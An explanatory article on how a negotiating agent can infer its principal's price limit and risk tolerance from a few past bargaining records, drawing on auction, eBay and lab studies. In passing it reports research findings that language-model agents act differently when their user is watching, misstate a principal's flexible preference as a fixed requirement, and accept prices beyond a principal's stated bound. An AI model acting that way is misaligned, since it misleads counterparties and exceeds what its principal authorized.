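# Learning a Person's Negotiation Style from a Few Examples Without Overgeneralizing

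## What an agent must know to bargain for someone

A negotiating agent is software that bargains on someone's behalf. It messages or phones a seller, a landlord or a phone company, makes offers, responds to counteroffers, and tries to close a deal. Most new negotiating agents run on large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. Several are already on the market. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) name Pine AI (Li's employer), which negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents haggled over real belongings of the company's employees.

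The agent works for a person, called the principal, and bargains with a counterparty, who may be a person or another agent. An ordinary chatbot does well by helping whoever is talking to it. Li and Shi point out that this approach is wrong in bargaining, because the speaker is often the counterparty, who may want the opposite of what the principal wants.

A loyal agent is of little use, though, if it doesn't know what its principal wants. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, lists the difficulty of drawing out people's preferences among the main obstacles to wider use of negotiating software. Agents are now far more fluent, but the obstacle remains. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each chatted with an AI model for about five minutes about their reading, then sent an agent to trade a book for them. The agents traded well, and the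 market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### The terms of a price negotiation

A buyer who would pay up to $60 for a used bicycle has a reservation price, or limit, of $60. This is the worst price at which they would still prefer a deal to no deal. The limit is a maximum for a buyer and a minimum for a seller.

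The Program on Negotiation's *price negotiation*, a guide from Harvard Law School, defines a buyer's limit as the highest price they would pay "in the current negotiation". Those last words matter. A limit belongs to a person in a particular situation, because it depends on the outside option, which is whatever the person has if no deal comes about. (Negotiation textbooks call the best of these alternatives the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement".)

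The legal scholar Russell Korobkin works through an example in an essay excerpted in *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010). Esau wants to buy Jacob's catering business but could buy another one for $190,000. If the two are equally good for him, his limit for Jacob's is $190,000, since above that he does better to buy the other. If Jacob's is worth $10,000 more to him, perhaps because it is closer to home, his limit is $200,000. If it is worth $10,000 less, his limit is $180,000. If Esau then calls more owners and finds a business like Jacob's for $175,000, his limit falls to $175,000, although neither Jacob's business nor Esau's tastes have changed. Similarly, an agent that learned a bicycle buyer's limit last spring might have the wrong number by autumn because the buyer's alternatives have changed.

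A budget is the most a buyer can spend, which can be higher than the price at which the buyer should walk away. Software designers sometimes use one where they need the other. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model buyers a product description, the retail price and a budget, and told them to get the lowest price they could and refuse anything over budget. In one condition the budget was 120% of retail. Hardly anyone would choose to pay a fifth more than retail for something they could buy in a shop, so that budget was no guide to when the buyer should walk away. The agents with high budgets also gave in more readily, despite their instructions, and some buyers offered more than retail.

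The target is the price the principal hopes for, and it is better for them than the limit. An agent that has only the limit can tell which offers to refuse but has nothing to aim for. Richard Shell, whom Folberg and colleagues also excerpt, argues that people who focus on their bottom line tend to finish just above it, while people with higher but still realistic goals do better. But Korobkin's later work, which the same chapter summarizes, found that high aspirations also make a negotiation more likely to fail.

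People don't clearly separate their target from their limit when they talk. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), a news article about the Zhu experiments, describes a buyer who "hoped to spend $500" on a phone and whose agent agreed to $900. If $500 was the buyer's target, the agent made a poor deal, but if it was the limit, the agent committed $400 that the buyer had never agreed to spend. The article treats it as a limit, though most people would use "hoped" for a target.

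A principal can state a limit and still leave the agent unsure what it is. In a used-car example from Li and Shi, the seller's briefing gives an asking price of $15,000, a minimum of $12,000 and a walk-away point below $11,500. The agent accepts $11,500, and Li and Shi mark this as breaking the seller's bound, so they must have meant $12,000 as the limit. Someone with only the briefing could reasonably have chosen $11,500 instead.

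Surplus is how much better the agreed price is than the principal's limit. The bicycle buyer, whose limit is $60, has a surplus of $6 if they pay $54. If they pay $66, they are $6 worse off than with no deal.

The seller has a limit too. If it is $50, then any price between $50 and $60 leaves both sides better off than no deal. In *More Terms in Negotiation*, a handout for an MIT course, Rowe calls the distance between the two limits the bargaining range. The range can be negative. If the seller's limit is $70, no price suits both sides, and they won't settle unless one of them changes their limit.

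A negotiation that ends with no deal is an impasse. An impasse is the right result when the range is negative, but people also reach one when a deal was possible. Kellogg School of Management's *DECS 452 Week 6* summarizes a classroom exercise that ran from 1987 to 2016, in which buyers had a limit of $4,100 or $5,100 and sellers a limit of $1,900 or $2,900, so the range was always at least $1,200. In the narrowest pairing, deals came out around $3,500, halfway between the limits, which gave each side a surplus of about $600. Yet 2.4% of those pairs made no deal, and 1.9% still failed when the range was $3,200. Each impasse lost the two parties at least $1,200 in combined surplus, though neither could be sure of this at the time because each knew only their own limit.

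### Demonstrations, and three of them

An agent can learn about its principal by studying how they have bargained before. A demonstration is a record of one of those negotiations, covering the offers, their order, the words that accompanied them and the outcome.

An agent usually has few examples of how a person negotiates. Most people seldom haggle, and when they do, it is often face to face and leaves no written record. The surviving message threads come from purchases that happened to go through a website, and they span different years and kinds of goods. Older threads become less informative as the person's outside options change.

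More records would not solve another problem, which is that the principal was probably trying to hide the number an agent most needs, the principal's limit. A demonstration contains moves, and a sensible buyer keeps the limit out of them because a seller who learns it can hold out for it. Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents not to reveal the budget unless they had to, and the used-car seller forbids her agent to disclose her minimum.

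Suppose the agent for the bicycle buyer has three demonstrations:

- The principal opens at $45 for a used bicycle. They refuse $57, insist on $54, and get it.
- The seller of a similar bicycle makes a final offer of $66, meaning an offer that the principal can only accept or refuse, with no further bargaining. The principal walks away.
- A colleague asks $20 for a lamp. The principal pays the full $20 without haggling.

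The agent does not know that the principal's true limit was $60 for each bicycle. Given that limit, buying at $54 brought a surplus of $6, accepting the $57 price the principal refused would have brought $3, and walking away from $66 avoided a loss of $6. The surplus on the lamp can't be calculated because nobody has said what the lamp was worth to the principal.

This example assumes that the principal's limit is $60 for both bicycles, but a real person's limit could change between the two negotiations. It might fall if they found a cheaper bicycle elsewhere, or rise if they lost a bus route.

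### What "negotiation style" runs together

A friend who had watched all three purchases might say that this person drives a hard bargain, except with people they know. People call this a negotiation style, meaning the regular features of how someone bargains, such as their opening offers, how fast they concede, their tone and their tactics. The friend's description is fair, but it makes a poor instruction for an agent because it mixes up what the principal wants, how much risk they will bear, and how they behave, which the agent has to treat differently.

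In a price negotiation, what the principal wants consists of a limit and a target. Neither is the same as what the principal says they want. Rowe separates a position, which is what someone says they want or must have, from an interest, which is why they want it. The $54 the principal insisted on was a position. Their limit was $60, so they would have been better off paying $57 than going home without the bicycle. An agent that took the insistence literally would store $54 as the limit and turn down good bicycles at $55.

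An agent can make the same mistake when it describes its principal's preferences to the counterparty. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "preference hardening" for presenting a principal's flexible preference as a fixed requirement. This is a commitment tactic, in which a negotiator describes a position as fixed, or as beyond their authority to change, to make the other side give way. People use these tactics too, and the principal may have been using one at $54.

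Risk tolerance, which is separate from the limit, is how readily someone risks losing a good deal for the chance of a better one. The principal took this risk by refusing $57, because the seller could have left. Of two buyers with the same $60 limit, one might take $57 at once and the other might hold out for $54.

A person's attitude to risk can also affect the limit itself, which makes the two easy to confuse. Korobkin's other example is Goliath, who is suing David and thinks he has a 75% chance of winning $100,000 at trial, so the trial is worth $75,000 to him on average. If he dislikes the gamble, the legal fees and the strain so much that a certain $50,000 would suit him equally well, his limit in settlement talks is $50,000. (If he badly wants a jury to vindicate him in public, it might be $85,000.) The $50,000 limit already includes his dislike of the courtroom gamble. Now suppose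 David offers $60,000. Goliath might accept it or refuse it in the hope of $70,000, depending on his risk tolerance, and an agent who knows only his limit can't tell which he would do.

Pan and colleagues measure two features of conduct that apply directly to the first bicycle negotiation. One is the average concession, which is the distance between the opening and final offers divided by the number of offers after the opening. The principal moved from $45 to $54, so the average concession was $9 if there were no offers in between. The other is the extremity of the opening offer, meaning how much of the bargaining range it claims. The agent cannot calculate this because it would need both parties' limits. If the seller would have taken $30, an opening of $45 sits in the middle of the range and is rather mild. If the seller's limit was $50, the seller could never accept $45. Calling an opening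 aggressive therefore depends on a guess about what both parties wanted.

Negotiating behavior can also change while preferences stay the same. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations between language-model agents, across seven games, and compared agents that had only written instructions with agents that could also consult a simulated user. The user's preferences were identical in both conditions, but opening offers were more aggressive when the agent could consult the user, by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The effect varied a great deal, and in one game, about dividing books, hats and balls, the opening offers became milder. Someone inferring the user's preferences from these offers would have reached different conclusions about the same user. The size of the effect may not carry over to people, but the paper also cites older studies in which human representatives bargained differently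 when the people they represented were involved.

Conduct is kept separate from the rest because mistakes in it have different consequences. An agent that gets the tone wrong may embarrass its principal in front of a colleague, while a courteous agent with the wrong limit may buy a bicycle for $66 when its principal would not pay that much.

The agent's three records leave three questions open. The first is how much the principal would pay at most for a bicycle. They have paid one price and turned down two others, and none of the three was $60. The second is why they refused $57. They may have been confident that the seller would come down, they may simply like to win a few dollars, or the bicycle may have been worth less than $57 to them. The third is whether the agent can learn anything about buying a bicycle from a stranger from the time its principal paid a colleague $20 for a lamp without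 haggling.

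## Reservation price: what offers, refusals and walking away reveal

The first thing the agent needs to work out is its principal's reservation price, or limit, for a bicycle. Paying exactly that price would leave the principal as well off with the bicycle as without it. (A buyer could go either way at exactly the limit. The convention here is that they accept.)

*How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2024), a study of haggling on eBay, defines a buyer's limit as what the good is worth to the buyer minus what their outside option is worth. Suppose a bicycle is worth $80 to the principal, and the alternative, taking the bus, is worth $20. The limit is then $60, because buying the bicycle at that price leaves them $20 better off, the same as taking the bus. Bargaining records can reveal only the difference. An agent that worked out the $60 from old message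 threads still couldn't tell whether it came from $80 minus $20 or from $65 minus $5. If the bus route closed and left the principal with no alternative, the limit would rise to $80 in the first case and $65 in the second.

### Numbers that look like a limit

An agent can mistake a budget or a target for the limit, and language models have treated a limit as a target even when given the right number. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (2024), Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues had two copies of an early Google model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, haggle. In the first trials, the agents sometimes compromised on a minimum acceptable price as if it were a target. Repeatedly instructing them that the minimum was absolute made this very rare.

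A market price can cap the principal's limit, but the limit may be lower. If a shop sells the same bicycle for $62, the principal's limit with a private seller can't be above $62, however much they love cycling, because they could go to the shop instead. But it could be $40 if they rarely cycle. Freyberger and Larsen use the same reasoning on eBay, where a buyer can pay the seller's list price at any time, even after haggling fails.

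A claimed last offer doesn't reliably reveal a buyer's limit. *Inferring implicit preferences from negotiation actions*, by Restificar and Haddawy, gives an example much like the first bicycle negotiation. The buyer opens at $45, turns down $57, calls $54 their last offer and gets the item for it. Because the seller accepted, we can't tell whether the buyer would have paid more. The bicycle buyer, whose limit was $60, could also have called $54 their last offer.

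People also name prices beyond their limits when the other side won't see those prices. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied American wholesale used-car auctions, where each seller gives the auction house a secret reserve price before the sale. If the highest bid falls short of the reserve, the seller can accept the bid anyway, end the talks or make a counteroffer. Among the car dealers who accepted at this point, the average reserve was $7,132 and the average price they took was $6,003. An agent that treated the reserve as the seller's limit would have been wrong by more than $1,000 on average.

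### What each act shows

Freyberger and Larsen derive their weakest bounds from two assumptions about buyers, neither of which requires the buyer to bargain well. They assume that a buyer never offers or accepts a price above their limit, and never walks away from a price below it.

A buyer who offers $54 has a limit of at least $54, because the seller might accept and the buyer would then have to pay. The same is true of a buyer who accepts a price of $54.

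A refusal in the middle of bargaining puts no ceiling on the limit. A buyer with a limit of $55 would refuse $57 because it is too much. A buyer with a limit of $100 would gain $43 by paying $57, but might still refuse if they were confident of getting the bicycle for $54. (How confident they would have to be depends on the gamble they are taking, which is a question of risk tolerance.)

Restificar and Haddawy infer more from a refusal. In their model, a buyer rejects an offer that is no better than having no deal, and makes a counteroffer only when the seller's price is acceptable but the buyer hopes to improve on it. Under this model, a buyer who answers $57 with $54 has a limit above $57. That happens to be true of the bicycle buyer, but a buyer with a limit of $55 would have good reason to make the same counteroffer.

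After a final offer, the buyer can't expect a better price from that seller. A buyer who refuses a final offer of $66 has therefore chosen no deal over a deal at $66, so their limit is below $66.

| What the buyer does | What it shows about the limit |
|---|---|
| Offers or accepts a price | It is at or above that price |
| Refuses a price and keeps bargaining | Nothing |
| Refuses a final offer | It is below that offer |
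| Loses the deal because the seller leaves | Nothing beyond the buyer's own highest offer |

### The limit for the bicycles

In the first bicycle negotiation, the principal offered $45 and later $54, so the limit is at least $54. The refusal of $57 adds no further bound. In the second, the principal walked away from a final offer of $66, so $66 is a ceiling on the limit. The lamp purchase shows that the principal's limit for that lamp was at least $20, but these rules don't support any inference from it about bicycles.

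If the limit was the same for both bicycles, it is at least $54 and less than $66. This interval is the feasible set, meaning all the limits consistent with the evidence. The true limit of $60 is in the middle, but $55 and $65 fit the records equally well, so picking the midpoint would be a guess. Asking the principal whether they would have paid $60 would cut the interval in half.

The principal's limit lies somewhere between $54, the highest price they have paid, and $66, the lowest price they walked away from. An agent that settles on a single number too quickly might treat either end of this range as the limit. If it uses $54, it could miss good bicycles that cost slightly more. If it uses $66, it might buy a bicycle at $65, which is $5 above the principal's true limit and so worse for them than no deal.

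Economists have made the first mistake with auction data. In an English auction, bidders call out rising prices until only one is left. Some earlier studies treated each loser's highest bid as the most that person would pay. Haile and Tamer (2003), in *Inference with an Incomplete Model of English Auctions*, tested this method on simulated auctions, where they knew the true valuations. With samples of 200 auctions and a minimum raise of 5%, the true distribution of valuations fell outside the method's 90% confidence bands over most of its range. The method did even worse when bidders sometimes raised the price by more than the minimum. It fails because bidders often stop well below their limits when someone else's bid raises the price too high for them to bid again.

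### Why completed deals supply no ceiling

Suppose the agent had fifty of the principal's purchases to study instead of one. Each would show a price the principal was willing to pay, and the highest would set a floor for the agent's estimate of the principal's limit. Purchases alone can't set a ceiling, however many there are. The principal may have refused many prices along the way, but the bargaining continued to a deal each time, so none of those prices was a final offer. A limit of $500 would be consistent with all fifty purchases.

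This matters because receipts and order confirmations are the records people are most likely to keep. A walk-away leaves no receipt, and may leave no written record if the buyer stops replying. Without the failed second negotiation, the agent would know only that the buyer's limit for the bicycle was at least $54.

Information from outside the bargaining can still put a ceiling on the principal's limit. If the principal could have bought an identical bicycle in a shop for $62 on the day of the purchase, their limit that day was at most $62. Freyberger and Larsen used the list price in this way for the most popular phone in their data, and the bounds on buyers' limits became much tighter.

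### Bounds from real markets

Haile and Tamer showed that weak assumptions can give narrow bounds on the most people would pay. They assumed that bidders don't bid more than they are willing to pay, and don't let a rival win at a price they would be willing to beat. Each bidder's limit is therefore at least what they bid, and each loser's limit is at most the winning bid plus the minimum raise. The winner's limit has no upper bound, and neither does the limit of someone who completes a purchase.

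They applied this to US Forest Service auctions of timber contracts in Washington and Oregon between 1982 and 1990. The median winning bid was $55,623 and the median gap between the top two bids was only $309, so the runner-up's limit usually lay in a narrow range. The resulting bounds on the distribution of valuations were tight, but they left a wide range for the most profitable minimum price. If letting the timber go cost the Forest Service $20 per thousand board feet, that price could be anywhere from $62.40 to $109.65. At the higher figure, the chance that nobody would bid was between 19% and 41%. A negotiating agent could face a similar problem, since slight uncertainty about someone's limit can leave the agent very unsure what price to insist on.

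Haggling between two parties usually reveals less than an auction, because there are no rival bids to expose the bidders' limits. Larsen used data on about 265,000 attempted sales from six auction houses between 2007 and 2010 to put bounds on sellers' limits. A seller's limit is at or below the highest bid if they accept it, and at or above it if they end the talks. A counteroffer establishes neither bound, at least in response to that bid.

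The width of Larsen's bounds is the share of cases in which the seller neither accepted nor refused, either because the seller made a counteroffer or because the buyer dropped out first. For cars that dealers were selling, this share is about 16% before any adjustment for differences between cars. So for a typical price, the data might show that between 50% and 66% of sellers had limits at or below it. The bounds are this narrow because about three quarters of these negotiations ended when the seller accepted or refused in the first reply.

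Freyberger and Larsen studied 12,012 eBay negotiations from 2012 and 2013 over 36 products, most of them used. Only 30% ended in a sale. In the rest, the buyer's highest offer averaged 64% of the list price and the seller's lowest price averaged 98%. If the buyer quit, the buyer's reservation price lies between that offer and that price, a range that is on average about a third of the list price wide. If the seller quit, the range has no upper limit unless the list price is used as one.

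With only the two weak assumptions, the upper and lower bounds on the share of buyers whose limits fell below a given price were 43 percentage points apart on average. For a price of $100, for example, the bounds might be 30% and 73%. This range is wide for a dataset of that size, mainly because haggling conceals buyers' limits, which a larger sample would not fix.

Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds, but some turn out to be false. If buyers who open higher (given the same list price) also have higher limits, the average gap between the bounds falls to 37 points. If buyers' limits are unrelated to the seller's list price, it falls to 23 points among the products where the assumption gives consistent results. But for 42% of products the lower bound rose above the upper bound somewhere, which would be impossible if the assumptions were true and the sample unlimited. Most of these crossings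 were small enough to be chance. The assumption that sellers who ask more have higher limits failed clearly for all 36 products, possibly because buyers and sellers could see things that the researchers couldn't, such as a cracked screen in a photo. An agent that takes a low opening offer as a sign of a low limit makes the same kind of assumption, with far fewer records to catch the error.

Some sellers had secretly told eBay to accept any offer above one price and decline any offer below another. Freyberger and Larsen treated these prices as close to the truth and used them to check their bounds on sellers' reservation prices. The two were consistent, except where the bounds relied on the failed assumption about sellers.

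All three studies pool many people to estimate how limits vary across a market. An agent has one principal, and knowing that 60% of buyers would refuse a price doesn't show whether this buyer would. The bounding rules still apply to a single person. But combining the bounds from two bicycle negotiations requires assuming that the person's limit was the same in both, and Freyberger and Larsen avoided that assumption. They kept only one negotiation per buyer for each product, partly because bounds that combine several negotiations soon become unwieldy.

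### Where the rules can fail

A verbal bluff does no harm if the agent ignores the words. "I can't go above $54" is neither an offer above $54 nor a refusal of a final offer, so it doesn't change the interval. A staged walk-out can do more harm. A buyer with a limit of $70 might leave at $66 hoping the seller will call them back, and the agent would then record a ceiling $4 too low. The ceiling is valid only if the buyer believed the offer was final. Freyberger and Larsen faced a similar problem because an eBay buyer can often make another offer after a seller declines one. When a buyer did so, Freyberger and Larsen treated the decline as the seller repeating their previous price. They counted a seller as quitting only if the buyer did nothing more.

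A floor inferred from an offer can also be wrong if the offer isn't binding. An eBay buyer must pay if the seller accepts, so they have good reason not to offer more than their limit. Someone who texts "maybe I could do $70?" to keep a seller interested has no such obligation.

If the outside option changes between negotiations, the records no longer describe the same limit. The first bicycle negotiation shows only that the limit was at least $54 that day, and the second shows only that it was below $66 on another day. Buying the first bicycle could have lowered the limit for the second, since a person who already owns one may not care much about another. If the agent allows for a difference of up to $5 between today's limit and the limit in each record, the interval widens from $54–$66 to $49–$71. If the principal had instead walked away from a final offer of $50 in the second negotiation,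 the $54 floor would be above the $50 ceiling, which would mean that the limit had moved or one of the rules had failed. But records can be consistent even when the limit has moved.

Limits can also change during a single negotiation, for example when a buyer finds a better price elsewhere. To make this less likely in their data, Freyberger and Larsen dropped every negotiation in which either side was dealing with someone else at the same time. That removed 54% of the data, and they still couldn't rule out that buyers were looking at other websites.

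An angry buyer can walk away from a price they would normally accept. Suppose the second seller was rude, and the principal refused $66 although the bicycle was worth $70 to them. Even if the rudeness lowered the principal's limit with this seller below $66, that ceiling would not apply to a polite seller the following week. Tedium can have a similar effect. Haile and Tamer note that when every bid takes effort, as in a multi-day internet auction, a bidder may sensibly let a rival win at a price they could have beaten. The bicycle interval is especially vulnerable because its ceiling comes from a single refusal. Without that refusal, the agent has only a floor of $54.

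The hardest case is a buyer who has no settled limit. Freyberger and Larsen assume that buyers know their limits before bargaining starts and learn nothing more about them during it, though they cite laboratory experiments showing that people can learn about their limits as they bargain. Haile and Tamer point to a related difficulty in auctions where rivals' bids carry information about what the item is worth. A bicycle buyer might take a seller's firmness at $66 as a sign that the bicycle is better than it looks, and become willing to pay more. Someone else might accept $62 on a sunny Saturday and refuse it on a wet Monday. No single limit would predict both answers, so the agent can't find one by narrowing the interval. It would do better to keep a range of prices that the principal might accept or refuse, and to check with them before committing to a price in that range.

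## Risk tolerance: why the same refusal has several explanations

When the principal turned down $57 and insisted on $54, they passed up a certain gain of $3 for a chance at $6. If the seller had walked away, the principal would have gained nothing. Whether this was a sensible bet depends on the principal's limit, how likely they thought the seller was to come down, and how they feel about such gambles. The agent can't observe any of these directly.

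### Measuring a dislike of gambles

Suppose someone can take $3 for certain or toss a coin for $6 or nothing. The coin toss is also worth $3 on average. A risk-neutral person doesn't mind which they get, a risk-averse person takes the certain $3, and a risk-seeking person tosses the coin.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain amount that someone would find exactly as good. For a risk-neutral person, the certainty equivalent of the coin toss is $3. Someone who would just as soon have a certain $1.50 is risk averse. (Goliath's $50,000 was his certainty equivalent for going to trial.)

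Economists usually describe this attitude with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount of money according to how much the person values it. They assume people choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the function is a straight line, the person is risk neutral. If it flattens as the amounts rise, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Going from $3 to $6 then adds less utility than going from $3 to nothing removes, so the person avoids the coin toss.

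The square root flattens in this way. The square root of 6 is about 2.45, so a coin toss for $6 has an expected utility of about 1.22, which is the square root of 1.5. The certainty equivalent is therefore $1.50, half the average payoff.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt used −u″(x)/u′(x) to measure how sharply a utility function u bends at an amount of money x. Multiplying this by x gives relative risk aversion, r. For the functions u(x) = x^(1−r), r is the same at every amount. For example, r is 0 for a risk-neutral person and 0.5 for someone with square-root utility.

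Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, estimated r by giving people ten choices between a safe lottery, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would choose the safe lottery four times and then switch to the risky one. About two thirds of the 212 participants chose the safe lottery more than four times. Someone with square-root utility would choose it six times. Just under a quarter of people did so in the main sessions, so square-root utility reflects fairly ordinary caution.

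### A counteroffer as a gamble

Restificar and Haddawy apply these ideas to haggling. In their model, a counteroffer leads either to a deal at the new price or to no deal, so a buyer who answers $57 with $54 has chosen a gamble over a certain price. Researchers often work out someone's utility function by asking which gambles they would accept, but a negotiator can hardly ask an opponent such questions. Restificar and Haddawy instead treat the opponent's counteroffers as answers. They intended the method for a seller's software studying a buyer, but an agent could study its own principal's records the same way.

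They prove three theorems about a buyer who makes a counteroffer. Applied to the first bicycle negotiation, they imply that:

- There is some certain price between $54 and $57 that the principal would have found exactly as good as holding out for $54. This price is the certainty equivalent of the gamble.
- The principal would also have held out for $54 if the seller had asked for more than $57.
- The principal would have preferred any price below $54 to holding out for $54.

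The claim about prices above $57 is open to doubt. The proof assumes that a higher asking price doesn't make the seller seem less likely to accept $54, but a buyer might well think it does. Suppose a risk-neutral buyer with a limit of $60 sees a 60% chance of getting $54 from a seller who asks $57, but only a 10% chance from one who asks $59. Holding out for $54 when the seller asks $59 is worth $0.60 on average, less than the $1 surplus from paying $59, so this buyer would refuse $57 and accept $59.

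Restificar and Haddawy also assume that haggling costs almost nothing, that neither side bluffs, and that preferences stay the same throughout. They set in advance how bad it would be for the buyer to end up without a deal, using the market price or an arbitrary constant, rather than inferring it. An agent that did the same would be assuming its principal's limit.

To test the method, the researchers simulated 97 negotiations (477 exchanges of offers) with buyers who followed the model's own rule for when to hold out. Each exchange put the buyer's certainty equivalent in an interval between the two prices. They then trained a small neural network on prices from either side of these intervals to predict whether a buyer would take a given price or hold out.

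Narrow intervals were the most useful. In the paper's sample dialogue, the buyer counters $66 with $45 early on, leaving an interval of $21, and counters $57 with $54 near the end, leaving $3. When the intervals averaged about a quarter of the full price range, the network correctly predicted which prices buyers would accept about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest, given that the simulated buyers followed the model exactly and real people might not.

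The network also doesn't separate a buyer's attitude to risk from their belief about the seller. This is a weakness for an agent, although Restificar and Haddawy present it as a strength because the method works without anyone knowing the belief. If the principal refused $57 because they could tell that one seller was bluffing, an agent trained on the refusal might hold out against another who isn't bluffing.

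### How confident the principal had to be

The gains of $3 and $6 depend on the principal's true limit of $60. Let p be the buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller will accept $54. A risk-neutral buyer holds out if 6p > 3, or p is above 50%. A buyer with square-root utility holds out if p√6 > √3, or p is above about 71%.

For any limit L above $57, the buyer holds out if p > ((L − 57)/(L − 54))^(1−r). The table gives this threshold for three limits.

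| Limit | Surplus at $57 | Surplus at $54 | Threshold if risk neutral | Threshold with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | $1 | $4 | 25% | 50% |
| $60 | $3 | $6 | 50% | 71% |
| $65 | $8 | $11 | 73% | 85% |

A buyer with a higher limit loses more if the seller leaves, so they must be more confident to hold out.

The refusal shows only that the principal's confidence was above their threshold, and the agent knows neither figure. All of these people would have refused $57:

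- a buyer with square-root utility and a limit of $58 who thought the seller 55% likely to come down
- a risk-neutral buyer with a limit of $60 who also thought it 55% likely
- a buyer with square-root utility and a limit of $65 who thought it 90% likely.

The three buyers would respond differently to the next final offer. At $59, the buyer with the $58 limit would walk away and the other two would buy. At $62, only the buyer with the $65 limit would buy.

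If an agent knew that the principal was risk neutral and 60% confident, it could use the formula to infer from the refusal that the limit was below $61.50, a much tighter ceiling than the $66 the principal walked away from. But if the agent wrongly assumed square-root utility, it would put the ceiling at about $58.70 and rule out the true limit of $60.

Experimenters face the same difficulty. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, considers disputes that end in an uncertain outcome, such as a trial, if the parties don't settle. Suppose a trial is equally likely to bring $100 or $200. If they know the odds, a risk-neutral person would settle for no less than $150, and a risk-averse person with square-root utility for no less than about $146. But if the risk-averse person believes the chance of $200 is 54%, their minimum rises to about $150, and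 an observer couldn't tell the two apart by watching them bargain.

Dickinson therefore measured both risk attitudes and beliefs. Participants made Holt and Laury's ten choices, with the payoffs doubled, and then bargained for 15 rounds with the same anonymous partner. The average participant was risk averse but too optimistic about what would happen without a settlement. Optimists were significantly less likely to settle, while risk attitudes had no statistically detectable effect on whether people settled. The beliefs measured were about the outcome of not settling, not about whether the other side would give in, but the result suggests that an agent should take overconfidence seriously as an explanation for its principal's refusal.

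### What would separate the explanations

Final offers would narrow down the limit without any assumption about the principal's attitude to risk. If the principal accepted a final offer of $59 and refused one of $61, their limit would be between those prices.

The agent could ask the principal what they believed about the seller. It should ideally ask before the seller replies, because if the seller gives in, the principal may remember having been more certain of that outcome than they were.

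The agent could then learn about the principal's risk tolerance from the refusal. If it knew that the limit was $60 and that the principal had been 60% confident, it could infer that r was below about 0.26, which would rule out square-root utility.

The agent could also offer the principal a choice with stated odds, such as a guaranteed $3 or a 60% chance of $6. A risk-neutral person would take the gamble, and someone with square-root utility would take the $3. The principal's answer doesn't depend on their beliefs about a seller, but it may not predict how they bargain.

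More refusals like the first would help much less. The principal forms a new estimate of their chances with each new seller, so ten more refusals would add ten more unknown beliefs.

### Impatience, awkwardness and the pleasure of winning

Impatience can look like risk aversion. Suppose the buyer knows the seller will accept $54, but only after several days of messages that the buyer would pay $4 to avoid. Holding out is then worth $2 to the buyer and accepting $57 is worth $3, so the buyer accepts. An observer might wrongly conclude that the buyer was afraid of losing the bicycle.

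Economists use two common models of bargaining over time. In one, the bargainers are worse off the longer they wait, and in the other, each refusal risks ending the talks. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, note that these models are strategically equivalent for people who maximize expected utility. Offers alone may therefore not reveal whether a buyer was worried about losing the deal or just wanted the bicycle by the weekend. The circumstances can help distinguish the two. If the seller is standing in front of the buyer and will answer at once, impatience is a poor explanation for accepting $57.

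Some people also accept prices because they dislike conflict. They may find it embarrassing to tell a seller that the price is too high, especially if they will see the seller at work the next day. This could be why the principal paid a colleague the full $20 for a lamp. The principal could also have feared that someone else would buy it, wanted to be kind, or thought the lamp was worth $50.

Other people enjoy haggling. Suppose the principal's limit is $60 and beating the seller down is worth $2 to them in itself. Getting the bicycle for $54 is then worth $8 to them instead of $6. If they are risk-neutral, they would hold out for $54 with a 38% chance of getting it, whereas they would otherwise need a 50% chance.

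The agent should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If the principal dislikes gambles, the agent should be cautious too, because the principal will go without a bicycle if the gamble fails. If they are merely tired of sending messages, the agent needn't give in early, since it can send the messages itself. And if they underestimate how often sellers lower their prices, an agent with better information about sellers should use it. An agent that copies the principal's acceptances and refusals would copy the fatigue and the mistaken beliefs as well. An agent that ignores those choices may fall back on its own default attitude to risk. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports that this default is close to risk neutral for most of the newest language models.

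### Whether risk tolerance carries over

A few negotiations reveal little about a principal's risk tolerance. Inferring it from other evidence, such as the principal's investments, hobbies, or answers to a short questionnaire, would work well if people had the same attitude to risk in every part of life.

The evidence on whether risk tolerance carries over from one area of life to another is mostly discouraging. In *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) used the original version of the now widely used DOSPERT scale to ask 560 students how likely they were to take various risks involving money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Scores in different areas had an average correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. So someone who is bold in one area is somewhat more likely to be bold in another, but there are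 many exceptions.

Haggling involves both money and social awkwardness, and the students' answers in these two areas were the least stable. When 121 of them repeated the questionnaire a month later, their new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.44 for money and 0.58 for social life, compared with 0.80 for recreation. The students also played a card game for real money, and how often they chose the riskier option correlated at only 0.28 with their financial scores.

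Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, gave a shorter version of the scale to 359 people. The variation in risk taking within each person, from one area to another, was about seven times as large as the variation between people. Some of this is probably because nearly everyone is more willing to take certain kinds of risk, such as disagreeing with a boss, than others. Even so, a single score for each person would miss most of the variation.

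Weber and colleagues attribute much of the difference between areas to how risky people think things are, rather than how they feel about risk. They cite research in which entrepreneurs liked risk no more than other managers did, but were too optimistic about the risks they were taking. The principal who refused $57 might likewise have an ordinary dislike of gambles but be unusually optimistic about their own chances.

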